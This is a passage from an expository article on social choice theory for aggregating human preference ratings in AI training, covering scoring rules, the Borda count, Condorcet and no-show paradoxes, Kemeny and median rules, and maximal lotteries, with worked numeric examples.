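Neutrality removes that freedom. Take three raters with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A gives back the same pool, so all three options must tie. A and B must also tie in a pool of two raters whose rankings differ only in that A and B have swapped places. Merlin shows that whenever A and B occupy every position equally often, one can assemble the pool by adding and subtracting symmetric pieces like these. A and B must then tie, so the comparison between them can depend only on how often each occupies each position. That gives points for positions,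 and by neutrality the points are the same for every pair. (Majority rule parts company with scoring rules here, because adding the three-rater cycle to a pool changes the margins while leaving the differences in scores alone.)

Myerson gives an example of a rule that breaks neutrality and meets reinforcement and continuity, but that no table of points can reproduce. It has four options and three possible ballots (red, yellow and blue). When the three colours are about equally common, the weights put option 1 ahead of 2, 2 ahead of 3 and 3 ahead of 1, and option 4 wins. Other rules can break neutrality and still add up points. For example, a developer can favour the current model by adding a tenth of a point to its score on every ballot, and the rule still meets reinforcement. A bonus of 10 points added once to the model's total violates reinforcement. If a challenger leads by 6 points in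 each of two pools before the bonus, the current model wins both, but the challenger wins the merged pool because its lead there is 12.

Continuity, the last condition, excludes the least. It rules out only rules that break ties with a second set of points. Merlin's example is plurality voting with second places as the tie-breaker. If 100 raters have the ranking A > B > C and 100 have B > C > A, then A and B tie on first places and B wins on second places. A thousand copies of this pool still select B. But if one more rater joins with the ranking A > B > C, A wins outright, so one person has changed the result for a pool of 200,000. Under plain plurality, the same rater would only have broken a tie. Young's other conditions alone allow scoring rules with any finite chain of such tie-breakers. A developer can ignore the difference, since these rules also meet reinforcement and exact ties are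 rare in large pools.

### Why the Borda count suits comparisons

Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count, a scoring rule, is the only rule that meets neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. *Faithfulness* means that a pool of one rater selects that rater's favourite. *Cancellation* means that if all the margins are zero, every option ties.

The general theorem makes this easy to check with three options. Suppose two raters submit the opposite rankings A > B > C and C > B > A. Each pair of options splits them one to one, so by cancellation all three options must tie. A and C each receive $s_1 + s_3$ points and B receives $2s_2$, so $s_2$ must be halfway between $s_1$ and $s_3$. Faithfulness makes $s_1$ the largest, so these are Borda points, up to a change of scale. Plurality voting violates cancellation here because A and C each get one first place and B gets none.

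Cancellation matters for AI because preference datasets contain comparisons rather than rankings. An option's Borda total is the number of times a rater prefers it to another option. In the French pool, two raters prefer B to A and five prefer B to C, so B gets 7 points. Merlin credits Smith, and also Fishburn and Gehrlein, with proving that no other scoring rule has this property. A developer who knows only how many raters preferred each option in each pair can compute the Borda count but not the plurality winner.

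Real raters compare only some of the pairs. *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (2022) extends the theorem to networks, where an arrow from the preferred option to the rejected one can represent each comparison. An option's score is then the number of its outgoing arrows minus the number of its incoming ones. For suitable collections of networks, only three rules satisfy neutrality, consistency and cancellation: selecting the options with the highest score, selecting those with the lowest, and always selecting every option. Approval voting, plurality and a version of Borda for partial rankings are special cases.

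Wins minus losses still add up across pools, so merging pools remains safe. But joining can make a rater's favourite lose if the developer decides which pairs the rater sees. Suppose A leads B by one point, and a newcomer who ranks A > B > C > D sees only two pairs, B against C and B against D. Honest answers give B two points and A none, so B overtakes A, the newcomer's favourite. A rater who compares every pair doesn't face this problem.

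### Ballots that are not rankings

Young's theorem covers only rankings, which excludes stars, thumbs and approval voting, where people mark every option they find acceptable. Myerson drops the restriction. The possible ballots can be anything, as long as there are finitely many of them. If a rule depends only on how many people submit each ballot, and meets reinforcement, overwhelming majority and neutrality, then every ballot $v$ gives each option $x$ some number of points $S_x(v)$, and the rule selects

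$$f(n) = \arg\max_x \sum_v n(v)\, S_x(v).$$

A ballot might be a rating from one to five stars for each response, a set of thumbs-ups, or a ranking with ties. Selecting the response with the most total stars fits the formula, but selecting the one with the highest median rating does not.

The theorem proves that the points exist but doesn't determine how large they are. Five stars could count as 5 points or as 100. The points for one response can even depend on the rest of the ballot, as when the developer subtracts each rater's average before adding. All of these rules meet reinforcement, so a developer needs another reason to choose between them.

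### Why joining cannot hurt

The proof that sums satisfy participation is nearly as short as the proof for mergers. Let $S(x)$ be the total before a newcomer arrives and $s(x)$ the number of points the newcomer gives to $x$. If $x$ wins without the newcomer and $y$ wins with them, then

$$S(x) \ge S(y) \quad\text{and}\quad S(y) + s(y) \ge S(x) + s(x).$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the totals leaves $s(y) \ge s(x)$, so the newcomer gives the new winner $y$ at least as many points as the old winner $x$. If the newcomer gives more points to options they like more, joining cannot replace the winner with one they like less.

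Some rules give the same points to options that a rater ranks differently. Under plurality voting, for example, second and third place both get zero points. If $s(x) = s(y)$, the inequalities imply that $x$ and $y$ tie before and after the newcomer joins, so only the tie-breaker could change the winner from one to the other. A fixed order of priority among the options prevents this, but drawing a new random winner each time does not.

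The argument also covers groups, even when their members disagree. If several people join at once and the winner changes, their combined points for the new winner must be at least as high as for the old one, so they cannot all have given the new winner fewer points. This rules out the earlier prisoner's dilemma for any rule that adds up points, as long as raters always give more points to the option they prefer.

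Participation only compares an honest ballot with no ballot, so raters may still do better by voting dishonestly. In the French pool, B beats A by 7 to 6 under the Borda count. If the three raters who prefer A dishonestly rank B last, the totals become 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and A wins.

The proof requires the points to follow the raters' preferences, and reinforcement does not ensure that they do. The earlier rule with 3, 0 and 2 points for first, second and third place meets reinforcement, yet a newcomer with the ranking A > B > C changed the winner from B to C. The inequality $s(y) \ge s(x)$ still held, because the newcomer's ranking gave C 2 points and B none, even though the newcomer preferred B to C.

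Participation doesn't imply reinforcement either. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, gives rules that satisfy each condition without the other and notes that scoring methods with sensible points satisfy both.

Myerson's paper relates the two conditions by showing that reinforcement implies what he calls *nonreversal*. Apart from ties, if a change in some people's ballots can replace $x$ with $y$ in one pool, the same change can never replace $y$ with $x$ in another. Joining is such a change, from no ballot to one. Suppose that adding a ballot $v$ changes the sole winner from $x$ to $y$ in pool 1 and from $y$ to $x$ in pool 2. Merge the two pools and include $v$ once. If $v$ is counted with pool 2, $x$ wins in both parts, so $x$ must be the sole winner in the merged pool. If $v$ is counted with pool 1, $y$ wins in both parts, so $y$ must be the sole winner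 in the same merged pool, which is a contradiction.

Under reinforcement, then, a given ballot always has the same effect on the contest between any two options, however everyone else votes. The German judges objected to votes that could either help or harm the voter's party, depending on the other votes. Reinforcement rules this out for any pair of options, but it still allows a ballot that always works against the voter's preference. Under the 3-0-2 rule, for example, the ranking A > B > C always helps C against B. Participation also requires the effect to favor the option the voter prefers.

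The only remaining condition for a scoring rule with a fixed tie-breaking order is that a lower position must never earn more points than a higher one. If third place earns more points than second, for example, we can build a large pool in which B narrowly leads C and every other option is far behind. Raters who rank B second and C third can then join until C overtakes B.

### What adding up costs

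In the French pool, the Borda count does not select A, the Condorcet winner. Changing the points only makes the rule fail in other pools. Berga, Correa-Lopera and Moreno (2019), in *Condorcet consistent scoring rules and single-peakedness*, studied a favourable case where the options lie on a line, such as short, medium and long answers. Each rater has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. With an odd number of raters, such preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner, but with seven or more raters no scoring rule always selects it.

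Two of their profiles are enough to prove this for seven raters and three answers. A scoring rule gives 1 point for first place, $w$ for second and 0 for third, with $w$ between 0 and 1.

| Raters | Condorcet winner | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 short > medium > long; 3 medium > long > short | Short | $4$ | $3 + 4w$ | $3w$ |
| 3 short > medium > long; 1 medium > long > short; 3 long > medium > short | Medium | $3$ | $1 + 6w$ | $3 + w$ |

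In the first pool, the medium answer overtakes the short one if $w$ is above 0.25. In the second, the long answer overtakes the medium one if $w$ is below 0.4, so every value of $w$ fails in at least one pool. Borda, with $w = 0.5$, fails in the first, and plurality, with $w = 0$, fails in the second.

How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants a broadly acceptable answer may be glad that the medium one wins in the first pool, where nobody ranks it last. Merlin reports that Borda is the only simple scoring rule that never selects a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other by a majority. A Condorcet winner never comes last in the Borda ranking, though it can come next to last. Rules that always select the Condorcet winner when there is one can't satisfy participation with four or more options and at least 12 voters, as Brandt, Geist and Peters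 proved in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016).

Scores from rankings also depend on which options are on the list. Without C, A beats B by 3 to 2 in the French pool, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Every rater in that pool places C directly below B, as they might place a slightly worse paraphrase of the same answer. So if the list starts with only A and B, someone who wants B to win can add a paraphrase of it. Under plurality voting, a paraphrase can instead hurt B by splitting its vote. If B leads A by 5 to 4 and a paraphrase takes two of B's five supporters, A wins.

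For AI this may be the more serious drawback, because a language model can produce unlimited paraphrases and the developer decides which responses go on the list. No choice of points will fix it. Brandl and Brandt prove that a non-random rule cannot satisfy both population-consistency and *cloning-consistency* if it meets a few mild conditions, such as continuity. Cloning-consistency requires that adding near-copies of one option not affect the others. Rules that select a lottery can meet both requirements.

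Using ratings is another way to avoid the theorem, which concerns rankings. If raters judge each response on its own, deleting C doesn't change the ratings of A and B. *Settling the Score* calls the corresponding condition *independence*, meaning that an option's collective score depends only on the scores people give that option. Mean ratings satisfy this condition. The protection is weaker in practice if raters see several responses side by side and adjust their rating of each one to the others shown.

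But adding ratings requires that the numbers mean the same thing for every rater. Suppose three raters give A a 4 and B a 3, while two others give A a 1 and B a 5. A's total is 14 and B's is 19, so B wins although most raters prefer A. The two who prefer B may care more, or they may just use more of the scale. The ratings are the same in either case, and so is the rule's compliance with both requirements. Even sincere yes-or-no votes have this problem. Myerson describes two voters who rank three options the same way, but on a scale from 0 to 1, one values the middle option at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. The first might approve only the top option and the second the top two.

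HelpSteer3-Preference raises the same question because it merged annotators from two vendors, and one vendor's annotators chose "better" where the other's more often chose "slightly better". One remedy is to rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Each ballot still adds fixed points that follow the rater's order of preference, so both guarantees still hold. But the other responses on the list again affect the result. If a rater gives A a 5 and B a 4, A leads by a full point when those are the only responses, but by only a quarter of a point when the list also includes a response rated 1.

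Rescaling by vendor is riskier. Suppose a developer divides each vendor's ratings by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, and adds the results. At the first vendor, ten raters give A a 4 and B a 3. The standard deviation is 0.5, so A leads there by 10/0.5 = 20 points. B has a rescaled lead of 19 at the other vendor, so A wins overall. Now an eleventh rater joins the first vendor and gives A a 5 and B a 1. A's raw lead there grows to 14, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.78, so the rescaled lead falls to 17.9. B now wins because a rater who strongly preferred A took part.

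## Majority-based and median rules: where merging and joining go wrong

Scoring rules meet both requirements, but they sometimes fail to select the Condorcet winner, a response that majorities prefer to each of the others. A developer who finds this unacceptable can use a rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. With only two responses, such a rule counts votes, and both requirements hold. With three, merging two pools can change the winner even when both pools chose the same response.

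### Nine raters who break reinforcement

Suppose six raters form one pool and three form another.

| Pool | Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A > B > C |
| 1 | 2 | B > C > A |
| 1 | 2 | C > A > B |
| 2 | 2 | B > A > C |
| 2 | 1 | A > C > B |

Pool 1 contains the three-rater cycle from Young's proof twice, so a rule that treats all raters alike and all options alike must select all three. In pool 2, B beats both A and C by 2 to 1, so the rule selects B. Since B is the only option that both pools select, reinforcement requires the merged pool to select B alone. The margins rule that out:

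| Pool | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Merged | +1 | +1 | +3 |

In the merged pool, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so A is the Condorcet winner and the rule must select it.

Breaking the tie in pool 1 doesn't help. If the rule selects only A from pool 1, for example, we can relabel pool 2 as two raters with A > C > B and one with C > B > A. Both pools then select A, but C is the Condorcet winner of the merged pool. Weakening reinforcement to population-consistency doesn't help either, because it still requires B to be among the winners of the merged pool, and a Condorcet winner has to win alone.

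Young and Levenglick first proved the general result that no rule can always select the Condorcet winner and also satisfy reinforcement. The usual version of their proof needs 13 raters. Brandt, Dong and Peters present the nine-rater argument in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) and credit it to Keyvan Kardel.

The conflict arises because pool 1 produces a tie despite having real majorities. Four of its six raters prefer A to B, but B is still among the winners because A loses to C by the same margin. These margins still count when the pools are merged. Some rules that select lotteries avoid the conflict because they always select the Condorcet winner and still meet population-consistency.

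If B has a positive margin over every other option in both pools, the margins add up and B is also the Condorcet winner of the merged pool. Merging two pools with the same winner can therefore change the winner only when at least one pool has no Condorcet winner.

### The smallest pools

The published figures for the smallest pool are eight and nine, and both are correct because they refer to different axioms. Brandt, Dong and Peters found that full reinforcement must fail somewhere once there are eight raters, while the weaker population-consistency must fail only from nine. Brandl and Brandt cite the same work for nine because their note is about population-consistency. The journal version, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2025), still gives eight for reinforcement.

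The proof for eight raters came from a computer, and nobody has a readable version that covers every rule. The shortest arguments the researchers could extract use hundreds of profiles. To show that seven raters are not enough, they constructed a rule that satisfies reinforcement for pools of up to seven and population-consistency for up to eight. It breaks ties with an intricate table of points that favors some options over others.

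Few developers would want a rule with built-in favorites, and if a rule must treat all raters alike and all options alike, reinforcement already conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner when there are five raters. Two raters with the rankings A > B > C and B > A > C produce a tie between A and B. (C cannot be among the winners, because reinforcement would then make C win after adding one rater with C > A > B, even though A would be the Condorcet winner.) Three more raters with A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B produce a tie among all three options. Reinforcement requires the merged pool to select both A and B, but A beats each of the others by 3 to 2 and so must win alone.

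### When a newcomer gets their last choice

Joining can go wrong in a similar way. Black's rule selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner if there isn't. Suppose four raters rank B > A > C and three rank A > C > B. B beats both A and C by 4 to 3, so it wins.

An eighth rater joins with the ranking C > B > A. This vote ties B and C at 4 to 4, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner and the Borda count decides. A, the newcomer's last choice, wins with 10 points to 9 for B and 5 for C. If the newcomer had stayed out, B, their second choice, would have won.

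Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and at least 25 raters, every single-winner rule that always selects the Condorcet winner has a no-show paradox in some pool. The problem is therefore not limited to rules that join two methods, as Black's does. Kardel lowered the number of raters to 21, and Brandt, Geist and Peters lowered it to 12, which is the exact bound.

Their proof for 12 raters is short enough to follow by hand. It starts with ten raters:

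| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A > B > D > C |
| 2 | D > C > A > B |
| 3 | B > D > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B > D |

Swapping A with D and B with C leaves the pool unchanged, so we can assume that the rule selects A or B. The same argument with the labels swapped covers C and D. Participation implies positive and negative involvement, so a winner must keep winning when a rater who ranks it first joins or a rater who ranks it last leaves.

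1. Two raters with A > B > C > D join, making 12. The winner must still be A or B.
2. Suppose it is A. Two raters with B > D > C > A leave and one with A > C > D > B joins. A must still win, but C now beats every other option by 6 to 5.
3. So B must win with 12 raters. One rater with D > C > A > B leaves, and B still wins. Two raters with C > A > B > D then leave. They must not gain by leaving, so the winner is now B or D.
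4. Suppose it is B. Two raters with B > A > D > C join. B must still win, but A now beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
5. Suppose it is D. One rater with A > B > C > D leaves and three with D > C > B > A join. D must still win, but B now beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

Every possibility ends in a contradiction. The result extends to longer lists of options, because the extra options can go at the bottom of everyone's ranking. The proof shows that a rule must fail somewhere among these pools, but not where a particular rule fails.

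### How a computer found the proof

Brandt, Geist and Peters found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. They created a variable for each pool and option, which is true if the rule selects that option in that pool. The conditions required the rule to select exactly one option in each pool, to select the Condorcet winner if there was one, and to satisfy participation whenever a rater joined. The solver either finds a rule that meets all the conditions or shows that none exists.

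A direct search would be far too large, because four options allow 24 rankings and there are $24^{12}$, or about 37 quadrillion, ways to assign those rankings to 12 raters. The researchers therefore began with rules that depend only on the margins, since many pools share the same margins. The formula for 15 raters still had 50 million variables and two billion conditions, but the solver finished in 50 minutes.

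This showed that rules based on margins fail with 12 raters but left open whether some other rule might succeed. The researchers extracted a small set of conditions that contradicted one another. The pools in this set used only ten of the 24 rankings, and the same four rankings appeared in every pool. They then searched only pools of this kind, without assuming that the rule depends on margins. The solver again found a contradiction, from which they derived the proof above.

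For pools of up to 11 raters, the solver instead produced a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner and satisfies participation. The rule is a table with 1,204,215 entries, one for each possible set of margins. A developer who asks three to five people to rank four responses to each prompt could use it, though the table would be difficult to explain to them. If a rule may select several tied options, the limit rises to 16 raters if they compare sets as optimists and to 13 if they compare them as pessimists.

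### How often joining backfires

Moulin's theorem does not establish how often the no-show paradox occurs, so Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel simulated six rules that always select the Condorcet winner and counted the profiles in which at least one rater would have done better by abstaining. The table uses Hofbauer's figures, which are the fullest, and lists the highest percentage found for any pool size under two assumptions about preferences. In the "random" columns, each rater's ranking is equally likely to be any ranking. In the "spatial" columns, raters and options are random points in a square, and raters prefer the options closest to them.

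| Rule | How it chooses | 4 options, random | 4 options, spatial | 30 options, random | 30 options, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Condorcet winner, otherwise Borda winner | 3.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Baldwin | Repeatedly removes the lowest Borda score | 3.9% | 0.4% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Nanson | Repeatedly removes Borda scores that are average or lower | 3.6% | 0.4% | 34.9% | 2.4% |
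| Maximin | Highest worst margin | 1.0% | 0.1% | 28.0% | 2.3% |
| Tideman | Smallest sum of losing margins | 0.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 2.4% |
| Copeland | Most pairwise wins, with draws counting half | 7.0% | 0.9% | 31.2% | 4.3% |

With four options, the paradox is uncommon under every rule. With 30 options, the assumptions about how rankings arise matter more than the choice of rule. Most of the rules have rates between 28% and 36% under random rankings, while all six stay below 8% in the spatial model. Real raters agree with one another far more than random rankings do, so the spatial figures are probably the better guide. Hofbauer also tried a model in which rankings scatter around a shared "true" ranking, where the highest rate with 30 options was 9.9%, for Black's rule. No rule is best throughout. Black's rule is the safest of the six for 30 options and random rankings, but the worst in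 the other two models.

These peaks all occur in pools of 3 to 51 raters. In larger pools the percentages fall towards zero, because a single rater seldom changes the winner. The paradox also seems rare in data from actual elections and surveys. Hofbauer checked 315 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found a no-show paradox in four. None of the four occurred under maximin or Tideman's rule.

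These numbers may not apply to an AI developer's annotator pool, because the simulations assume that every rater ranks every option and that only one person considers abstaining. A vendor may add hundreds of annotators with the same training and similar tastes in a single week.

Two like-minded raters can change the winner in a large pool by abstaining. Hofbauer reproduces the example with which Fishburn and Brams introduced the paradox, an instant-runoff election with 1,610 voters. A has 501 first places, B has 500 and C has 609. B is eliminated, and C then beats A by 966 to 644. If two voters with the ranking A > B > C stay home, A has only 499 first places and is eliminated instead. B then beats C by 917 to 691, a result the two absentees prefer because they rank B above C.

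Failures of reinforcement also seem to be rare. *Voting Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, 2025) cites simulations by Courtin and colleagues, who found that failures were infrequent under all the Condorcet rules they studied, and least frequent under maximin.

### Maximin and the limit of three options

Moulin's theorem requires at least four options. Moulin also showed that with three, a Condorcet rule can avoid the no-show paradox. Maximin, with a fixed order for breaking ties, is such a rule. It selects the option whose worst margin against any other option is highest. A Condorcet winner always wins because it is the only option whose worst margin is positive.

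To see why joining is safe, suppose a newcomer ranks A > B > C. Both of A's margins rise by one and both of C's fall by one, so their worst margins do the same. B gains one against C and loses one against A, so its worst margin changes by at most one. No option can therefore gain on A, and C cannot gain on any option. If A was winning, it still wins, and if B was winning, C cannot overtake it. If C was winning, the result cannot get worse for the newcomer, who ranks C last.

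This argument fails with four options because a rater then has two middle choices, whose worst margins can move in opposite directions. For example, a smaller version of the pool in the proof above has one rater each for A > B > D > C and D > C > A > B, and two each for B > D > C > A and C > A > B > D. The worst margins are as follows.

| Option | Worst margin with six raters | Worst margin after A > B > C > D joins |
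|---|---|---|
| A | −4, against C | −3, against C |
| B | −2, against A | −3, against A |
| C | −2, against D | −1, against B and D |
| D | −4, against B | −5, against B |

B and C tie at first. If the tie-breaking order favors B, the newcomer changes the winner from B to C, despite preferring B. If the order favors C, a newcomer with the ranking D > C > B > A changes the winner from C to B, despite preferring C. Brandt, Geist and Peters showed that no way of choosing among maximin winners avoids the paradox once there are four options and seven raters.

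If a developer shows raters only three responses to each prompt, maximin is close to the only choice. Brandt, Dong and Peters proved that a rule for three options must select from among the maximin winners if it always selects the Condorcet winner, avoids the no-show paradox and gives the same result when every rater is duplicated.

One such rule is Nanson's. With three options, each rater gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second, and options with more points than there are raters go into a majority runoff. In the eight-rater pool where Black's rule selected A, A gets 10 points and B gets 9, so both enter the runoff, which B wins by 5 to 3. The newcomer who ranks C > B > A is therefore not hurt by joining. These rules still violate reinforcement, as the example of nine raters at the start of this section shows.

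Developers with longer lists of options can weaken the majority requirement instead. Hofbauer describes a result by Holzman, who let a rule choose an option other than the Condorcet winner as long as no overwhelming majority prefers another option to the chosen one. With four options, such a rule can satisfy participation if "overwhelming" means more than three quarters of the raters, but not if the threshold is any lower. The threshold rises with the number of options, so majorities have less protection on longer lists.

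### Kemeny's rule and whole rankings

Young and Levenglick used Kemeny's rule, which selects whole rankings, to reconcile majority rule with reinforcement. For each possible ranking of the options, the rule counts the pairs that each rater orders the opposite way and adds up these counts over all raters. It selects the ranking with the smallest total. If there is a Condorcet winner, that option comes first in the selected ranking.

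Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for rankings because a ranking's total disagreement with the merged pool is the sum of its totals with the two separate pools. If one ranking has the smallest total in both pools, it also has the smallest total in the merged pool. The argument is the same as for scoring rules, except that the totals are for complete rankings instead of single options, and a lower total is better.

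The nine-rater example is consistent with this. Pool 1 produces a three-way tie between A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and pool 2 selects B > A > C. B can come first in both pools, but they share no complete ranking, so reinforcement for rankings doesn't constrain the merged pool's ranking, which is A > B > C. A developer who uses only the top option will still see the reversal.

Participation follows the same pattern. Can, Ergin and Pourpouneh (2017), in *Condorcet versus participation criterion in social welfare rules*, proved that under Kemeny's rule a rater who joins never gets a ranking that disagrees with their own on more pairs. (If several rankings tie, they compare the best one for the rater with and without them.) But the winner can still change for the worse, and four raters are enough:

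| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | D > C > B > A |
| 2 | C > B > A > D |
| 3 | B > A > D > C |
| 4 | A > D > C > B |

The four raters' own rankings tie under Kemeny's rule. Suppose the tie-breaking order selects D > C > B > A, which puts rater 2's last choice, D, first. Without rater 2, the other three would have produced A > D > C > B. Rater 2 prefers A to D, so joining hurt them if only the winner matters. But joining helped them if we count the pairs on which the result disagrees with their own ranking, since there are three such pairs when they join and four when they stay out.

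The other three tie-breaks give the same result with a different unhappy rater. Brandt, Geist and Peters use this kind of symmetry to prove that selecting the top option of a Kemeny ranking always violates participation in some case if there are at least four options and four raters.

The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how the developer uses the ranking. It suits a leaderboard, where people read the whole list, although it probably won't satisfy a company whose model drops from first place. It is less useful when the system shows users only the top response. Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute for long lists. Ten models can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and as Hofbauer notes, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

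### Medians

A developer can also limit the influence of extreme raters by selecting the response with the highest median rating, which is the middle rating when a response's ratings are put in order. A rater who wants to help a response gains nothing by giving it a 10 instead of a 7 if 7 is already above the median. Unlike the mean, however, this rule provides neither guarantee.

Suppose three people rate responses A and B from 0 to 10, and two more then join, each giving A a 10 and B a 9.

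| Raters | Ratings of A | Median of A | Ratings of B | Median of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1, 4, 8 | 4 |
| All five | 4, 5, 6, 10, 10 | 6 | 1, 4, 8, 9, 9 | 8 |

A wins before the newcomers arrive and B wins afterwards, although both newcomers prefer A. Their ratings are above the old medians of both responses, so each median moves up one place in its list. A's median rises one point, to 6, while B's rises four points, to 8. The size of each rise depends on the gaps between other people's ratings, not on how much the newcomers like each response. With means, A would have gained on B, since each newcomer rates A one point higher than B.

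Merging fails for a related reason. Here two pools of three raters each select A:

| Pool | Ratings of A | Median of A | Ratings of B | Median of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 6, 6 | 6 | 5, 5, 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 9 | 1 |
| Merged | 0, 0, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 2 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 9, 9 | 5 |

A's median is one point higher than B's in each pool, but B's is three points higher in the merged pool. An option's merged median can be anywhere between its medians in the two pools. Here, A's is 2, the bottom of its range from 2 to 6, and B's is 5, the top of its range from 1 to 5. The merger is safe if A's lower median is above B's higher one, which a developer can check before merging.

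Most of the raters in this example may even prefer A. In each pool, the rater who gives A a 0 may also give B a 9, while the other two rate A one point higher than B. Four of the six raters then prefer A, but the median rule still selects B after the merger.

Some developers remove the highest and lowest ratings of each response and average the rest. With three raters, this leaves only the median, so A still wins in both pools. In the merged pool, the remaining ratings are 0, 2, 2 and 6 for A and 1, 5, 5 and 9 for B. These average 2.5 and 5, so B wins again.

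## Randomised rules: maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback

In pool 1 of the nine-rater example, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 2. A rule that selects options can only declare a tie in this cycle, and that tie led to a contradiction when the second pool joined. A rule that selects lotteries can instead give each option a third of the probability. This suits language models, because a trained policy is already a probability distribution over responses.

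### The margins as a game

Suppose two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice. The player whose option has a positive margin over the other option wins points equal to that margin from the other player. In pool 1, a player who always names A loses 2 points to an opponent who names C. A player who names each option a third of the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does.

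A *maximal lottery* is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average in this game. If $p(x)$ is the probability of option $x$ and $M(x,y)$ is the margin of $x$ over $y$, the condition is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } y.$$

The minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists, and linear programming can find one quickly. A Condorcet winner beats every other option head-to-head, so it gets all the probability. Brandl and Brandt trace the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and note that there is exactly one maximal lottery when an odd number of raters give strict rankings.

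When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 1, the lottery gives A 3/9, B 1/9 and C 5/9. C gets the highest probability despite its narrow win over A, because only B beats C, and A's large win over B keeps B's probability low.

### Merging two pools

Population-consistency follows in two lines. If $p$ never loses on average in either pool, then for every option $y$

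$$\sum_x p(x)M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_x p(x)M'(x,y) \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \sum_x p(x)\,[M(x,y)+M'(x,y)] \ge 0.$$

The merged margins are the sums in the last expression, so $p$ is also maximal in the merged pool. (Uneven assignment undoes this proof, because the merged margins are then no longer the two pools' margins combined with the same weights for every pair.)

The nine raters no longer cause a contradiction. Pool 1 selects only the equal lottery and pool 2 selects B with certainty. They have no lottery in common, so consistency allows the merged pool to select its Condorcet winner, A.

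Maximal lotteries still fail full reinforcement. If three raters' rankings form a cycle, the only maximal lottery is the equal one, and the same is true for three raters whose rankings form the reverse cycle. Reinforcement therefore requires the equal lottery to be the only one selected when the pools merge, but every margin is then zero, so every lottery is maximal. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) say in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that maximal lotteries satisfy reinforcement, but strictly speaking they satisfy only the weaker condition, a difference that matters only when more than one lottery is maximal.

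A more serious limitation is that two pools must select exactly the same lottery before the axiom applies. Agreement on the most likely option is not enough, as these two pools of nine raters show:

| Pool | Rankings | Probability of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 A > B > C; 4 B > C > A; 2 C > A > B | 56%, 33%, 11% |
| 2 | 3 A > C > B; 4 C > B > A; 2 B > A > C | 56%, 11%, 33% |

A is the most likely outcome in each pool. In the merged pool, however, A loses to both B and C by 10 to 8, and B and C tie, so every maximal lottery gives A zero probability. A tester who compares only the most likely responses would report a failure, even though the rule does not violate population-consistency.

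### The only rule that also handles near-copies

*Composition-consistency* is a stricter version of cloning-consistency, the condition that near-copies of one option must not affect the others. It applies when every rater ranks a group of options next to one another, though raters may order the options within the group differently. The rule must give the group the total probability that a single representative would have received, and divide that probability among the members as if they were the only options.

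*Random dictatorship*, which picks a rater at random and selects their favourite, violates this condition. Suppose two raters have the ranking A > B′ > B and two have B > B′ > A, where B′ is a paraphrase of B. If B and B′ are the only options, each gets 50%. When A is added, B gets 50% and B′ gets nothing, because the rule no longer counts how A's supporters rank B and B′. A gets 50% with or without the paraphrase, so the rule still satisfies the weaker cloning-consistency.

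*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proved that selecting all maximal lotteries is the only way to satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency. The theorem describes a profile by the share of raters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt's 2026 restatement covers finite pools of individual raters and adds mild background conditions. Duplicating the pool must not change the result, and a huge group must outweigh a tiny one except in ties. When several lotteries tie, adding some single rater must be able to leave only one lottery selected. The selected set must also contain every mixture of its members. With one rater and two options, the rule must not select only the option the rater likes less.

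The theorem fails without that last condition, because a rule that reverses every rater's preferences and then selects the maximal lotteries meets both consistency axioms. Population-consistency also depends on adding up the margins unchanged. If a developer cubes each margin before solving the game, the rule still satisfies composition-consistency but violates population-consistency, since the cube of a sum is not the sum of the cubes.

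The theorem assumes that the number of possible options is unlimited. If the number is finite but at least five, some other rules also satisfy both axioms, although the lotteries they select are still approximately maximal. This assumption matters little for a language model, because its possible responses are practically unlimited.

A maximal lottery selects one option with certainty exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and spatial preferences in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. In related simulations with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of being selected. Brandl and colleagues concede that many people would object to choosing a president this way, and suggest using maximal lotteries for repeated, low-stakes choices such as the next song on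 an internet radio station. A chatbot also makes many choices, but someone who asks it one medical question receives only one randomly drawn answer.

### What joining does for a rater

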